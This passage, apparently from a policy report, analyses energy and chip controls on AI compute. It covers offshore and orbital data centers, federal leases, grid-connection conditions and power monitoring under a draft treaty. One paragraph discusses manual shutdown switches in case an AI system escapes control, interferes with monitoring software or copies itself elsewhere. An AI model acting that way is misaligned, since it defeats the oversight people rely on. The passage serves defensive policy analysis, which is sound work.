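Those 11 days were enough in 2026 because most of the gas kept arriving. The reserve could cover the loss of the Qatari third alone for about a month while Taiwan looked for other suppliers. By 3 March Taiwan had already replaced the Qatari gas it expected to miss later that month, and it could call on backup power plants that didn't burn gas, according to *No power rationing required* (Shan and Khan, 2026). The energy minister of a "major" gas-producing country, which Taiwan didn't name, then promised to meet any further needs, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says it has assurances over LNG supplies from ‘major’ country*.

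This was expensive. Taiwan's government proposed a supplementary budget of $19.8 billion, and Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* reports that nearly 70% of it would go on energy subsidies and investment. But Taiwan solved the problem by spending money, much as American companies waiting for a grid connection have.

Money would be much less useful if China blockaded Taiwan, because a blockade could cut off every supplier, whereas closing the Strait of Hormuz cut off one. Taiwan's stored gas would last 11 days at the normal rate of use, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. Coal supplies another 35%, but Taiwan imports that by sea too.

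The government could make the gas last longer by cutting off other customers to keep the chip factories running. Generating all of TSMC's electricity from gas would take around 3.3 million tonnes of LNG a year, or less than one tanker a week, assuming the power plants are 50% efficient. But it's hard to say how long a government would ration electricity to 23 million people to protect chip exports, and TSMC also depends on suppliers and workers who need power.

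Fuel and chips are therefore not fully independent. American chip controls are powerful largely because so much of the world's chip production is in Taiwan. That concentration also means a fuel blockade could stop new chips from reaching American companies. Existing data centers in the United States would keep running on domestic gas. But the record for compute at a single site has been doubling every seven months, so if new chips stopped arriving for seven months, the largest site could have about half the compute it would otherwise have had. China would lose less, since the export controls already deny it most of TSMC's best chips and Huawei can use factories on the mainland.

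A wider disruption of shipping in East Asia could reduce supplies of both energy and chips at once. South Korea, home to two of the three main makers of memory chips, depends on imported gas, as do many data centers in the region. Those data centers could lose part of their power just as replacement chips became unavailable.

Taiwan is trying to reduce the risk. In October it announced that its state oil company would invest up to $4.4 billion in a gas project in Alaska and buy 6 million tonnes of LNG a year once production begins, according to Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026). That is nearly twice what TSMC's factories would need, and the tankers could cross the Pacific without going near the Gulf, though a Chinese blockade could still stop them. The Atlantic Council recommends building more renewable power and restarting Taiwan's nuclear plants,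 which could keep generating for much longer than 11 days without a fuel delivery.

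## Data centers at sea and in orbit: what control remains without a grid

A data center that makes its electricity from waves or sunlight doesn't depend on fuel shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. One that drifts in international waters or orbits the Earth also needs no land, grid connection or air permit. A few companies are trying to build such sites, partly to escape the kind of opposition data centers have met in Texas and Ireland. After candidates critical of data centers did well in the American elections of November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", according to Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific*.

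### What exists so far

Panthalassa, a startup in Oregon, has built Ocean 3, a 52-metre steel vessel that carries GPUs and was undergoing final checks before going offshore. The vessel floats upright. Waves drive seawater up a pipe into a pressurised reservoir, and the water then spins a turbine. The hull also uses the waves to move, so the vessel needs no engine, and it has no anchor or cable. Jacobs, in *This startup just raised $140 million to build wave-powered AI data centers*, adds that the sea cools the chips and that results travel to land over satellite links such as SpaceX's Starlink.

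Ocean 3 generates about 30 kilowatts, enough for 23 H100s. Panthalassa plans a commercial version, Ocean 4, for 2027, with about 200 kilowatts.

SpaceX's plan is far larger, but none of it has launched. In January 2026 the company asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to let it launch up to a million orbital data centers. The FCC approved most of the plan on 25 November. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026) gives an average of 175 kilowatts of computing power per satellite. Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since announced a rack of 72 chips for the network, which SpaceX calls Starmind, and that the first satellite should go up in 2027.

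Other companies have flown small tests. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram satellite with five Nvidia chips, including an H100, reached orbit in November 2025. Its owner says it has trained a language model on the works of Shakespeare (Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026)). The satellite probably uses a kilowatt or two. In October 2026 Google launched a satellite with four of its own AI chips, according to Newcomer's *The New Space Race*.

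The table compares the two main projects with the largest site on land.

| | Status | Power (kW) | Number needed to match Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean 3 | Built, not yet offshore | 30 | 41,500 |
| Ocean 4 | Planned for 2027 | 200 | 6,200 |
| One Starmind satellite | First launch expected in 2027 | 175 | 7,100 |
| Colossus 2 | Operating | 1,246,000 | 1 |

A million Starmind satellites would have 175 GW of power, about three times what all the world's data centers drew on average in 2025. Starcloud is designing a 200-kilowatt satellite so that SpaceX's Starship rocket can carry 50 at once. If Starmind satellites are about as large, launching the full network would take 20,000 flights. At SpaceX's record rate of 165 orbital flights in a year, that would take 121 years. Musk's target of 30 Starship launches a day would cut it to under two years.

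SpaceX has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report relayed by Via Satellite (2026). The FCC's deadlines allow for long delays. SpaceX will lose its authorisation unless it has one satellite working by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035 (IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026)).

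Both designs are much better suited to running finished models than to training large ones. Suppose a fleet of vessels trained a model with a trillion parameters, with a copy on each vessel. Each update would require sending about two terabytes, which takes more than four hours over a satellite link of one gigabit per second. A laser link of 200 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds, still too slow for a run that updates the model every few seconds. Scher and Thiergart point to methods that let sites exchange updates less often, so this obstacle may shrink. For now, a government worried mainly about large training runs has little reason to look for them offshore.

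### Which controls survive

| Point of control | At sea (Panthalassa) | In orbit (Starmind) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, land and air permits | Removed | Removed |
| Chip purchase | Intact | Intact |
| Export licence for the chips | Unclear | Weakened |
| Operator's nationality | Intact | Intact |
| Ship registration or launch licence | Weak, because owners can choose a flag | Strong |
| Cable landing or radio spectrum | Cable removed; satellite link remains | Weakened; ground stations remain |
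| Power equipment | Weak | Weak |
| Fuel | Removed | Removed |
| Repair | Weakened | Replaced by new launches |

Chips are as hard to get for a data center at sea or in orbit as for one on land, because they come from the same few factories. Officials can also count them before a vessel leaves port or a rocket takes off. Export licences are a less dependable control. Under American export rules, launching something into space is not an export, so an American company doesn't need an export licence to put chips in its own satellite. The rules do cover taking goods out of the country by sea, but they depend on the country of destination, and a vessel that stays in international waters doesn't have one.

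The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies may matter more. Five linked Ocean 4s filled with H100s would exceed its limit of 12 million TPP, the US government's measure of chip performance. A single satellite could exceed it too, because Starmind's rack would have about 14 million TPP if regulators used Nvidia's advertised speed for running models. The rule applies worldwide, and the US government could clarify in one sentence whether that includes orbit.

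An American operator has to obey American law wherever its machines are, but the owner of a ship can register it in another country. On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to the authority of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries sell registrations to almost anyone. Flying no flag gives the owner less protection, because any country's warships may then board the ship. The law of the sea gives coastal states control over energy production from water and wind within 200 nautical miles of the shore. An operator that wants to run a wave-powered data center without asking permission has to place it further out than that, where repairs are harder.

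Satellite operators can't avoid their home country's rules by registering abroad as easily as shipowners can with a flag of convenience. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for authorising and supervising what its companies do in space, and an American company needs a federal licence even to launch from abroad.

Launch is also much more concentrated than electricity. Few companies can put heavy satellites into orbit, and both Starcloud-1 and Google's test satellite flew on SpaceX rockets. A launch company can refuse one customer while serving others, and the refused customer would need years to develop its own rocket. Cowboy Space, a startup, is trying to build one that would carry five racks of Nvidia chips. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, is waiting for the FCC to approve its own orbital data centers, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval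 to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). By the definition of a chokepoint, a company that moves its computing to orbit to escape the grid therefore replaces a weak chokepoint with a strong one. SpaceX is the exception because it owns the rockets, so only a government could stop it from launching.

### Radio, lasers and ground stations

The FCC's control of radio frequencies gives it limited control over Starmind, because the satellites will mostly communicate by laser, which needs no spectrum licence, and will pass their data through Starlink to the ground (the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026)). The November order covers only radio for backup and emergency control of the satellites. SpaceX must stop transmitting if another operator documents interference (Trading Center's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center*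 (2026)), but that would shut off only the backup radio and leave the lasers working.

Data from orbit still has to come down through ground stations, which governments license. SpaceX needs a separate licence before any Starmind satellite connects directly to a ground station, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026). A country that didn't want its citizens to use a model running in orbit could refuse ground stations on its territory, but it could not stop the model from serving other countries.

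Panthalassa depends on another company's satellites. A satellite company has to know roughly where each vessel is to aim a beam at it, and it can end the service. SpaceX could therefore locate and disconnect a Panthalassa vessel much as a utility can a data center on land. The important difference is that the vessel's chips would keep running whatever work they already had, even though its business with customers would end at once.

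### Inspecting and stopping a remote site

The FCC's order requires SpaceX to report every six months on the satellites it has deployed, moved and retired, but not on what they are computing. The satellites would be very hard to hide. At 25% efficiency, solar panels that produce 175 kilowatts cover about 500 square metres, the size of two tennis courts, and each satellite also needs large radiators to shed heat. Astronomers opposed the project because they expect the satellites to spoil their view of the stars.

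Scher and Thiergart stress that physical inspection can often make up for the lack of reliable technical monitoring, but inspectors cannot visit a data center in orbit. Any sensor would have to be installed before launch, though the operator could not tamper with it by hand afterwards. A data center at sea is easier to reach. A coast guard can board the vessel or tow it away with its flag state's consent, and port authorities can detain it when it comes in for repairs.

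Data centers at sea or in orbit also have no neighbours to monitor or challenge them. In Memphis, it was mostly residents and campaigners who documented xAI's turbines and went to court over them.

If Starmind's satellites last about five years, as Starlink's are designed to, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year to maintain a network of a million. A government that refused further launches would cut the network's computing power by roughly a fifth each year. That is slower than switching off a substation but faster than waiting for Ireland's existing data centers to close.

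### Sunlight, gas and uranium

Once the equipment is in place, no supplier can cut off a data center's sunlight or waves. These energy sources are also why the sites are built in units of a few hundred kilowatts. A company that wanted hundreds of megawatts in one place at sea would probably burn gas, as existing floating power stations do, the largest of which produce more than 400 MW.

Running a floating data center on gas would restore much of the control lost when it moved off land. A site that generated 1 GW continuously would use around 1.2 million tonnes of liquefied gas a year if its generators were 50% efficient, which is one full-sized tanker every three weeks. Anyone who could stop the tankers could shut the site down within weeks, and the deliveries would be easy to spot. If the site moored near a gas terminal, it would be back in some government's waters.

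A nuclear reactor would need far fewer deliveries. A 1 GW reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year and typically refuels every 18 to 24 months. But the fuel is enriched uranium, and four groups do almost all commercial enrichment: Russia's Rosatom, China's CNNC, France's Orano, and Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners. Reactor fuel is the energy source most like chips because it comes from a few suppliers, new plants take many years to build, and governments already license its sale. Unlike chips, uranium has also been tracked by international inspectors for decades.

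Many small reactor designs need uranium at a higher enrichment than ordinary power plants use, and fewer suppliers sell it. In December 2022, the American company TerraPower delayed its first reactor by at least two years because the only commercial source of the fuel was Russia, which had invaded Ukraine. The US government has since paid for new enrichment capacity, but the delay shows that a lack of fuel can hold up a power plant even when it has money and political support, and there is no comparable example involving grid queues or gas turbines.

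Fuel controls, like controls on chip sales, work only if the supplier acts before delivery. They also do nothing against states that enrich their own uranium. A reactor that has just refuelled can run for up to two years, and the newest American submarines never refuel at all. Scher and Thiergart mention that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A 60 MW reactor could power ten of the 5,000-chip clusters that they worry a state might hide. Russia already operates a 70 MW floating nuclear power station, enough to run and cool roughly 40,000 H100s.

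A developer trying to avoid government control would probably not choose uranium as its power source, so reactor fuel could be a useful chokepoint only if large remote sites were impractical without it. That is unlikely at sea, where gas is an alternative.

### Does escaping the grid matter?

Arguably, the lack of a grid connection matters very little, because chips are the real control. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips partly because chips are closer to the activity regulators want to control. A rule based on the size of a data center would also catch sites that have nothing to do with AI, including classified government networks that no state wants to open to foreigners. Officials can know which chips a company bought and where they went whether the electricity comes from a utility, a turbine or the sun.

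*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats ruling out hidden data centers as a separate task from checking the ones a country has declared. Inspectors can verify every declared chip and still miss a building full of smuggled ones. When chip controls have failed in this way, a utility may still notice the power demand of a site on land, or a local official may ask about its generators, but neither can happen if the site is offshore.

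The second argument is sound, but today's offshore projects hardly add to the danger it describes. A company with 100,000 smuggled H100s would need about 640 Ocean 4s or 730 Starmind satellites to house them. It could instead divide the chips among twenty ordinary buildings on land, as in Scher and Thiergart's example. That would cost far less and attract less attention than a fleet of steel buoys or a series of rocket launches. Going offshore helps companies that don't mind being seen but want to avoid asking local governments for permission.

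The size of offshore sites could change this. A cheap vessel that generated tens of megawatts without fuel would be a serious alternative to a data center on land, and Panthalassa's investors hope factories can build vessels quickly. But wave power has a long record of disappointment, and Mike Schroepfer, one of those investors, concedes that the "common wisdom" is that it's too expensive.

How much control remains also depends on how many companies make good AI chips. If Chinese factories eventually sold them freely around the world, a chip register in Washington would cover a shrinking share of computing, and governments would need other ways to find and stop the rest. On land, they could use the power supply. At sea, they would have little besides the satellite link and the authority of the country whose flag the vessel flies. In orbit, they could still restrict access to rocket launches,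 unless launches became as widely available as chips.

A moratorium that applies to building sites, such as Abbott's, has no effect on a vessel in the Pacific. If the law applied to companies and any large group of chips they control, an American operator could not avoid it by leaving the grid. It would also have to leave US jurisdiction, and would then need the US government's permission for its next shipment of chips.

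## Proposals to combine energy controls with chip controls

Several people have proposed using both energy and chip controls, because someone who gets past one might still run into the other. The US government adopted a mild version in January 2025 and dropped it six months later.

### Federal land in return for AI testing

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites on federal land that they could lease to AI companies. The sites were for "frontier" data centers, those able to produce a model about as good as the best of its time. According to the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), the aim was to build them "at speed and scale".

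*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) promised developers help with permits and power, which delay many of them. Federal agencies would aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The Energy Department would require grid operators to report where they had spare connection capacity, then work with them to connect the sites by the end of 2027. In return, developers would accept conditions in their leases.

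| Subject | What the lease would require |
|---|---|
| AI models | An agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to cooperate in evaluating models developed, run or stored at the site |
| Security | Adherence to standards for protecting the site, its equipment and the models |
| Investors | Reports on who was financing the site and the AI, and limits on anyone the government objected to on security grounds |
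| Government use | Access to the models for national security work, on market terms or better |
| Electricity | Enough new clean power to match the site's consumption hour by hour |
| Chips | An appropriate share of American-made advanced chips, or a plan to start using them |
| Costs | Payment for everything the project needed, including transmission lines |

Applicants also had to describe the training they planned, which no American utility requires. But the agreement with the AI Safety Institute covered only research and evaluation, and none of the lease conditions let the government stop work on a model that did badly in those evaluations.

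Developers had good reason to accept testing. At Epoch AI's prices, a year's delay costs a 1 GW site $3.6 billion in idle servers and buildings, and cooperating with evaluators would cost far less. The clean power condition was more expensive. If matching consumption hour by hour added $40 to each megawatt-hour, the site would pay about $350 million more a year, which would cancel the saving from starting a year earlier after about a decade. New clean plants might also have taken longer to build than the data center. The clean power condition could easily have deterred more developers than the testing condition did.

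Any company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, and a reckless developer with its own gas turbines would not have needed to apply. The order would therefore have given the government access only to the models of companies that volunteered.

### What replaced the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025, before the deadline for developers to start building. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, offers loans, grants, tax incentives, faster environmental reviews and federal land to AI projects that need more than 100 MW, and to factories that make chips, turbines or transformers for them (AGORA, *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025). It doesn't require developers to have their models tested or to use clean power.

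The new order counts only power "dedicated to AI inference, training, simulation, or synthetic data generation" towards the 100 MW, where inference means running a finished model. Officials therefore have to decide how much of a site's power is for AI before granting the benefits. They would have to make the same judgment under a safety rule.

The Department of Energy (DOE) kept the plan to use federal land. In July 2025 it chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. That September it asked companies for proposals for three of them, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons, picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in South Carolina. The site would have a 1 GW data center with its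 own power generation (NNSA, 2026). A group that includes the power company NextEra plans to redevelop the Kentucky site, according to Nuclear News' *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* (2026).

A federal landlord has an advantage over a utility because the power plant also stands on its land. The lease could require the operator to shut off both the on-site generators and the grid supply in an emergency, which would avoid the gap that Ireland's rule on self-generation created. The NNSA could ask for such a clause, or for model evaluations, during negotiations, but the new executive order does not instruct it to.

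Conditions that depend on an executive order last only as long as the president wants them. American chip controls have the same weakness, and the Trump administration loosened some of them in the same few months.

### Conditions on the grid connection

Some advocates of energy controls would attach conditions to grid connections, which most large data centers want. A developer asking for several hundred megawatts would have to disclose who owned the site, who its main customers were, whether it would train or run leading AI models, and what backup power it had. The authorities could withhold the connection until they had satisfactory answers. They could also offer a faster connection or a more reliable supply to developers who cooperated.

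Independent auditors would then check the answers. Supporters say the utility would only need to see a certificate from an AI regulator, and wouldn't have to judge whether a model is dangerous. They compare this to a new building, where the utility often waits for an inspector to approve the wiring before it turns on the power.

The checks would continue after the site opened. A data center can look the same from the outside for years while its owner installs better chips, takes on new customers or starts running a much more capable model. Operators would have to report such changes, much as Québec's miners need permission to use their electricity for something else. The European Union already requires annual reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 390 H100s, but the reports cover energy performance, not AI.

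In an emergency, officials could order a particular site to shut down. Supporters want the law to specify in advance who could give the order, on what evidence and for how long, and to require a review afterwards. The site would need manual switches, and the order would have to cover its generators and batteries and prevent the computers from restarting automatically.

Supporters of hand-operated switches want them in case an AI system gets out of its developers' control. Such a system might interfere with software meant to monitor or stop it, but it could not interfere with a circuit breaker that only a person can open. Supporters add that a system that needed a particular building would also need its staff, fuel and cooling, so it might have to wait longer before acting against people, which would give them more time to notice. Both arguments depend on the system being unable to leave the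 building, because a shutdown order might come too late if the system had already copied itself to spare chips elsewhere.

Supporters acknowledge that the plan could fail or do harm. Governments may decide that the danger is too speculative to justify the cost, or lobbyists may weaken the rules so much that they have no effect. Developers may generate their own power, split projects between sites or move abroad. A shutdown could disrupt essential services in the same building. Officials could abuse their new powers, and energy regulators may be poorly suited to using them.

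The Memphis case suggests that evasion and official reluctance are both likely. Disclosure has a better record, since nearly all the developers in the Texas queue answered the state's survey. An emergency shutdown would be harder, because a government would have to act against a company it might depend on, possibly at very short notice.

### What power monitoring can show

A national rule on grid connections doesn't cover foreign projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty that would cover them. MIRI is an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead the agreement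 and press other countries to join.

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site and register the chips. They would then have to give two weeks' notice before moving any of the chips.

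The limit of 16 comes from how long an illegal training run would take. An H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and gives Scher and colleagues' judgment of how useful power monitoring would be in finding them. It assumes 1.275 kilowatts of IT power per chip.

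| H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Useful to a country's own authorities? | Useful to foreign inspectors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 128 | 3 hours | Somewhat | Very |
| 10,000 | 13 | 28 hours | Somewhat | Very |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 12 days | No | No |
| 100 | 0.13 | 4 months | No | No |
| 16 | 0.02 | 2 years | No | No |

Power monitoring doesn't help with most of the clusters the draft covers, since the smallest use less electricity than 20 American homes. But most AI chips are in a small number of large data centers, so power monitoring could still cover a large share of the world's computing power.

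Monitoring electricity use would help foreign inspectors more than a country's own officials. A government can order its companies to report their chips and check the answers against sales records. Another government may not believe those reports, but it can see large transmission lines in satellite images. Scher and colleagues also expect countries to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. They propose sending inspectors to any site with unexplained demand and suggest visiting every aluminium smelter, where CSIS notes that a large data center could be hard to detect.

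*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include a register of where chips are, and five include power monitoring. A register tracks chips from the factory onward, while power monitoring is meant to find chips that are already missing.

### Why load alone does not identify AI

An analyst looking for hidden AI in electricity records would search for sites that use a lot of power day and night. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospitals also fit that description. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite American government figures for 137 of them with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, several times what the Colossus 2 data center needs.

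Most large data centers are used for work other than AI. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW. Pilz and Heim gave this range a 70% chance of containing the true number, but thought it was probably too low because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on data centers that companies run for their own use.

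A hundred inspection teams, each checking two sites a week, could visit 1,325 data centers and 137 cryptocurrency mines in under two months, though the factories would take additional time. The same teams would need about three years to inspect the 30,000 data centers that may draw more than 0.1 MW. An AI cluster of that size would also be hard to distinguish from a supermarket with many refrigerators, and the United States has millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers.

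The MIRI draft would allow companies to keep running existing models but not to train more powerful ones. Both activities can use the same chips and a similar amount of electricity, so even at a known AI data center, inspectors could not tell from an electricity meter whether the company was breaking the rules. They would have to examine the computing itself.

A power meter is much more useful for confirming that a site is off. The draft would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. If a data center that should be idle draws 100 MW, inspectors can tell that something is wrong without knowing what the chips are doing. They would already know where the site was, so they would not have to pick it out from thousands of others.

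Satellite images can help where electricity records fall short, and they don't require a foreign utility's cooperation. One researcher's software for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test but missed all four smaller ones. That is a single study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Combining images with electricity records helps because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power.

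These measures work less well against owners who try to hide their sites. A site with its own generators, for example, may not appear in a utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners didn't try to conceal them, but that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 could stay hidden if the owners did.

Counting chips lets inspectors put an upper limit on how many could be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's data to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. That would still be a lot of chips, but too few for a secret project with ten million. Electricity records can't set this kind of limit, because nobody can list every generator in the world.

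Power monitoring will also become less useful as AI becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. AI hardware also performs about 40% more computation per watt each year. Together, these trends cut the power needed by a factor of about 4.2 each year. A training project that needs 100 MW today would need about 24 MW next year and less than 6 MW the year after, too little to detect reliably with satellites or electricity records. MIRI proposes banning much of the research that makes training more efficient, but such a ban would be far harder to negotiate than a system of meters.

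### How much a second control adds

How much energy controls would add to chip controls depends on whether the same developers can evade both. Suppose 100 developers break an international limit on training, and chip controls miss 20 of them while energy controls miss 50. These numbers are invented, but chip controls miss fewer in this example because chips are easier to track than electricity.

| How the failures overlap | Missed by chip controls only | Missed by energy controls only | Missed by both |
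|---|---|---|---|
| They fall on different developers | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| They are independent | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| They coincide as far as possible | 0 | 30 | 20 |

Suppose that, out of 100 developers, chip controls miss 20 and energy controls miss 50. If the failures are independent, energy controls catch half of the 20 developers who evaded the chip controls, and 10 evade both. If the failures coincide, everyone who can evade the chip controls can also evade the energy controls, so adding energy controls catches nobody new. Energy controls catch 50 developers in both cases, but they improve on chip controls alone only by catching developers the chip controls missed.

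Energy controls and chip controls would miss different developers if smugglers tended to use ordinary large buildings on the grid, while companies with private power plants bought their chips openly. xAI, for example, had private power in Memphis and bought its chips openly. Conversely, a company that smuggled 50,000 chips would evade the chip controls, but its request for a 100 MW grid connection could expose it.

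Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia may be closer to the independent case. They can hide their identities from the rental companies, and it may be mostly chance whether their data center is large enough to attract attention.

Energy and chip controls can both fail against a government running a secret project, because it controls its own power stations and may have smuggled chips or its own chip factories. Both can also miss very small clusters, which leave little trace in sales records or electricity use. A well-connected company could escape both controls if the same officials were willing to exempt it. The supplies of energy and chips can also fail together. A blockade of Taiwan, for example, would cut off both fuel and new chips.

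A real population would include all of these. Suppose that of the 20 developers who evade the chip controls, eight work for governments with their own power supply, six have clusters too small to notice, and six are companies with large sites on the grid. Energy controls would catch only the last six, leaving 14 undetected. Energy controls would catch 50 developers in total, but chip controls would already have caught 44 of them.

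The overlap between people who evade chip controls and people who evade energy controls would probably grow once governments announced both. A smuggler who knew that officials were checking grid connections would have a reason to avoid the grid. Research into how people evade today's controls will therefore tend to overstate what a second control would add. But private power costs money, takes time and may require permits, so some smugglers would be unable to switch and others would give themselves away by trying.

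### Objections and replies

Developers could respond to strict energy controls by building abroad, where those controls don't apply. This is a serious problem, but governments could reduce it by adding chip controls. The United States could refuse to license chips for a foreign data center unless it accepted the same inspections and shutdown rules as an American one. It has already attached security and reporting requirements to chips for the UAE. The MIRI draft would similarly deny AI chips to countries that refuse to join. Both approaches rely on control of the chip supply to enforce energy rules abroad, so they would lose their force if China began exporting good chips in large numbers.

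A shutdown could also cut off a hospital's records or a bank's payments if their computers were in the same building. Scher and colleagues would discourage operators from keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, and they think governments could shut down data centers without much collateral damage. That is plausible for a campus built for training, but less so for an ordinary cloud data center. Operators could declare essential services in advance and put them on separate circuits, but a company that wanted to be hard to shut down would still have an incentive to host as many of them as it could. Regulators would need to block that arrangement before it began, because there wouldn't be enough time to move a hospital's systems during an emergency.

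Others worry that a government could use its knowledge of every large data center's customers against political opponents, or might threaten to switch off a site to influence what its owner published. MIRI replies that its agreement is less dangerous than allowing a handful of people to control superintelligence, and that narrow powers, public reporting and international oversight would limit abuse. The first argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely soon. For everyone else, limiting the rules to very large sites is a better answer. An energy threshold of 100 MW would affect a few rich companies, whereas MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would reach universities and small businesses.

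Energy regulators know little about AI, but they would not need to know much if another agency did the testing. Executive Order 14141 divided the work this way: the Energy Department would provide land and help with power, and the AI Safety Institute would evaluate models. But the testing agency needs experts and legal authority. The institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to rely on agreements that developers signed to get a federal lease. Without a similar body to issue certificates, a utility would have to connect every applicant or make judgments it isn't qualified to make.

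One objection to adding energy controls is that the time spent on them could go into better chip controls instead. In the mixed example above, adding energy controls reduces the number of developers who escape control from 20 to 14. Improving the chip controls until they missed only 14 would do the same, perhaps with fewer new laws. The largest known leak, Huawei's dies from TSMC, supports this objection. Better checks on customers could have prevented it, and no American control on electricity could have stopped Huawei from using the dies in China.

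Supporters can reply that different officials would do the work. Engineers at a Texas grid operator, for example, would not otherwise be investigating chip smuggling. This is a good argument for disclosure, because developers already fill in long forms to get a grid connection, and a few questions about chips and customers would add little work. It is less convincing for emergency shutdowns, which would probably take years of lobbying and compete with chip controls for legislators' attention. Koopmanschap and Barten make a related point about research. They think the search for hidden data centers will decide whether an international agreement succeeds, but they don't recommend concentrating on it, because progress may be easier on tracking new chips and monitoring those governments already know about.
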